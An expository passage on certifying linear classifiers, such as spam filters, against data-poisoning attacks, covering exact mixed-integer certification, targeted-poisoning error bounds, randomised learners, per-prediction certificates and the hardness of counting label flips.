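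Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the worst attack exactly. They write the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Its variables include the altered examples, a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changed each example, and the weights after every gradient step. The objective can be the number of mistakes on a given test set. The solver keeps track of the best attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage any possible attack could do. When the damage from the best attack equals the upper bound, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

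The problems that this method can handle are tiny. All the experiments used linear models, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 examples |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 9, computed from 2 | Flip labels |
| Diabetes (regression) | 320 | 10 | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 each |

On Halfmoons, the solver proved its answer optimal within the hour only for five flips or fewer. There are about 75 million ways to choose five of 100 labels to flip, and 1.2 billion to choose six. Faster methods that bound the weights step by step could not certify any accuracy above zero in these experiments.

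Each certificate applies to one set of starting weights, one order of the data and a fixed number of training steps (16 on Iris, for example). A user who retrains with a different random seed needs a new certificate. But the certificate applies to the classifier that training produces, even if training stops well short of the minimum of the hinge loss.

### An adversary who knows the target

In the targeted model, the adversary sees the training sample and one randomly drawn message, then replaces up to a fraction η of the sample to make the learner misclassify that message. The error is the share of messages for which the adversary can succeed.

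Suppose a sample of 10,000 emails contains ten rare templates with ten copies each, and linear classifiers can label these templates in any combination. At η = 0.001, the adversary can replace ten emails. Without knowing the target, it can relabel every copy of only one template, which is 0.1% of mail, but if it knows the target, it can relabel whichever template the target belongs to, so all ten templates, or 1% of mail, are vulnerable. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that when some classifier in the class is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. For linear classifiers without an offset, d is the number of features.

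The learner from Hanneke and colleagues splits the sample into about 7ηn blocks, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. In the example there are 70 blocks of about 143 emails. Ten replaced emails can affect at most ten blocks, so the vote is wrong on a message only if at least 25 of the other classifiers are wrong on it too. If each of those has an average error of e, the vote is wrong on at most 70e/25 = 2.8e of messages. A classifier trained on 143 examples has an error of order d/143, or 7% at d = 10, which puts the bound on the vote's error at about 20%. That is about 20 times the rate dη, which is 1% here, so the constant matters a great deal. Hanneke and colleagues leave its best value open.

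The method is fast because linear programming can fit a classifier to every untouched block, but the resulting vote is not a linear classifier. Another version returns a single linear classifier, with an error of order d³η. At d = 10 and η = 0.001, d³η is 100%, before including any constant factor.

When no classifier is perfect, poisoning can add more error. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that the error can exceed the best classifier's by order √(dη), and that a randomised learner can keep the excess to that order, up to logarithmic factors. The table shows both rates at η = 0.001, without constants or logarithms.

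| VC dimension d | A perfect classifier exists: dη | No perfect classifier: √(dη) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Without a targeted adversary, empirical risk minimisation has an error of about 2η, or 0.2%, in all three rows if a perfect classifier exists and the sample is large enough. With 10,000 features, the noise rate would have to be one in a million for dη to fall to 1%.

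The proven constants for the second rate are very loose. At d = 10 and η = 0.001, the lower bound, √(dη)/36, is 0.28%, while the upper bound, 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), is about 2,000%. For d = 10, the upper bound falls below 100% only when η is under about one in 2.3 million. More data does not remove the extra error, because Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a fixed clean distribution on which this error keeps returning to order √(dη) as the sample grows.

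### Why the learner needs randomness

Suppose readers are evenly split on whether a newsletter is spam, so any fixed answer is wrong half the time. A deterministic learner that counts 10,000 reports must switch from "ordinary" to "spam" at some count, say 5,000. The honest count typically varies by about 50 by chance, so an adversary that can change 150 reports can nearly always push the count to either side of 5,000. The adversary looks at the target's label and makes the learner give the other answer, which raises the error from 50% to nearly 100% with only 1.5% of the reports changed. In general, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a targeted adversary can force any deterministic learner to at least about twice the error of the best classifier.

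A randomised learner can avoid this by taking a majority vote of a random subsample of about 1/η reports. At η = 0.001 that is 1,000 reports, of which the adversary has changed one on average. A single vote matters only when the others are almost tied, which happens with probability at most about 2.5%. The less common label may also win the vote by chance, which adds a similar amount of error, so the total extra error is of order √η, or about 3%. With ten equally common newsletters, the adversary can make all its changes within the target's tenth of the reports. It then changes 1% of those reports, and the extra error rises to order √0.01, or 10%.

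Chornomaz and colleagues choose one of m classifiers at random, with each classifier's probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is its share of mistakes on the training set and t = √(ln m/η). Changing a fraction η of the examples moves each L by at most η, so the probabilities change little. A larger t would favour accurate classifiers more strongly but make the choice easier to manipulate. There are infinitely many linear classifiers, so the learner first uses a small random subsample of about √(d/η) examples to choose a finite set that represents them. With d = 10 and η = 0.001, the subsample has about 100 examples and a roughly 90% chance of containing no corrupted ones. The analysis does not account for computing time.

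The random choices do not have to stay secret. The learner can draw one number r between 0 and 1 and answer "spam" whenever r is below the original learner's probability of answering "spam". To cause a mistake, the adversary has to push this probability as far as possible toward the wrong answer, and the same changes to the data do that whatever r is. Seeing r therefore gives the adversary no advantage, as long as the clean distribution does not depend on r.

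### Certifying one prediction

Block voting also produces a certificate for each prediction. If 60 of the 70 classifiers vote "spam" and 10 vote "ordinary", at least 25 votes must change to produce a tie. Each example belongs to only one block, so replacing 24 examples cannot change the answer. The user can compute this number from a training set that is already corrupted. If the adversary replaced at most 24 examples, training on the clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

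Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma (2022) certify instead that a prediction is correct, even against an adversary who knows the target. For linear classifiers, counting training mistakes is enough to do this. Suppose some linear classifier separates spam from ordinary messages perfectly, and at most ten of a spam filter's training examples are false. That classifier then makes at most ten mistakes on the training set. If every linear classifier that labels a new message "ordinary" makes at least eleven, the message must be spam. This still holds if the adversary also deletes examples, since deletions add no mistakes. If each label is given by some linear classifier with ten mistakes or fewer, the filter can pass the message to a person.

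How often a message needs a person depends on the number of features. For Gaussian data with a boundary through the centre, any classifier that makes at most ηn mistakes has a clean error of at most about 2η under nasty noise, given enough data. At η = 0.001, its boundary is within 0.36° of the true one, so a message needs a person only if its direction from the centre is within 0.36° of the true boundary. That is at most 1.5% of messages with 10 features, but it can be 47% with 10,000, because in high dimensions most points lie at a very small angle to any given boundary.

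The count is hard to compute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the same quantity from the attacker's side, as the fewest training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the target a chosen label. This equals the fewest mistakes a linear classifier can make on the original labels while giving the target that label. They show that deciding whether this number is below a threshold is NP-complete.

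The proof translates the vertex cover problem, the problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. Each point and each link becomes a training example, and flipping the label of a point's example corresponds to choosing that point. The proof sketch doesn't account for the offset. For a triangle, the weights (3, 3, 3, 0) with an offset of −5 give the target the chosen label without any flips, although a vertex cover needs two points. Adding enough copies of the all-zero example with label +1 fixes the proof by preventing a negative offset.

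Since the exact number is out of reach on large datasets, Gupta and colleagues bound it from both sides. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve an integer program exactly on each and add up the results. Any classifier that gives the target the chosen label must make at least the minimum number of mistakes on every part, so the sum is a valid lower bound. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the chosen label, train a classifier and count its mistakes on the original data. They tested 15 datasets on an eight-core computer. These are three of the results, averaged over test points:

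| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 and 4) | 1,404 | 16 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Film reviews (SST, BERT features) | 6,920 | 768 | 0.00 | 1,142 |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 41 | 87 | 2,542 |

On average, computing the upper bound took under two minutes per test point, and computing the lower bound took under four. For one handwritten 0, flipping two labels was enough for some linear classifier that fits the data to classify the image as a 4.

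Only the lower bound can certify a prediction, and it is often zero. Linear classifiers can usually fit any labelling of a part that has no more examples than features, so such a part adds nothing to the bound. Even on Census Income, the lower bound was above zero for only 15% of test points and above 500 for 5%. Honest examples that the true classifier gets wrong also count against the bound, so a lower bound of 500 certifies a prediction only if these and the corrupted examples together number fewer than 500.

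The count does not measure how many flips would change the answer of a classifier trained with the hinge loss, since such a classifier need not fit all the labels. On a version of the film reviews with 300 features, Gupta and colleagues report an average upper bound of 1,758 flips. An earlier tool by Yang, Xu and Yu, which uses knowledge of the learner, found sets averaging only 67 flips, and retraining on those flipped labels gave the desired answer 61% of the time. For empirical risk minimisation, the count does give a stability certificate. If the best classifier that answers "spam" makes 20 mistakes and the best that answers "ordinary" makes 50, changing the answer takes at least 15 flips, because each flip can narrow the gap of 30 by at most two.

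### What a certificate must state

To use a certificate, a reader needs the following information:

- The changes it covers, and whether it counts them relative to the clean examples or to the whole training set.
- Whether the computation started from clean data or from data that may already be corrupted.
- Everything about training that must stay the same, including the filter, the loss, the penalty on the weights and, for an exact certificate, the random seed and the order of the data.
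- Whether the filter's settings come from trusted data. If they come from the training set, the certificate must allow the attacker to influence them.
- The quantity it bounds. This may be the hinge loss, the error on the clean training examples, the error on fresh mail, the stability of one answer or its correctness.
- Any remaining assumptions about the clean data, such as a perfect linear classifier, and how to count honest examples that violate them.
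- Whether the number is a proven bound, an approximation or the result of the strongest attack anyone has tried, along with the probability that a proven bound fails.
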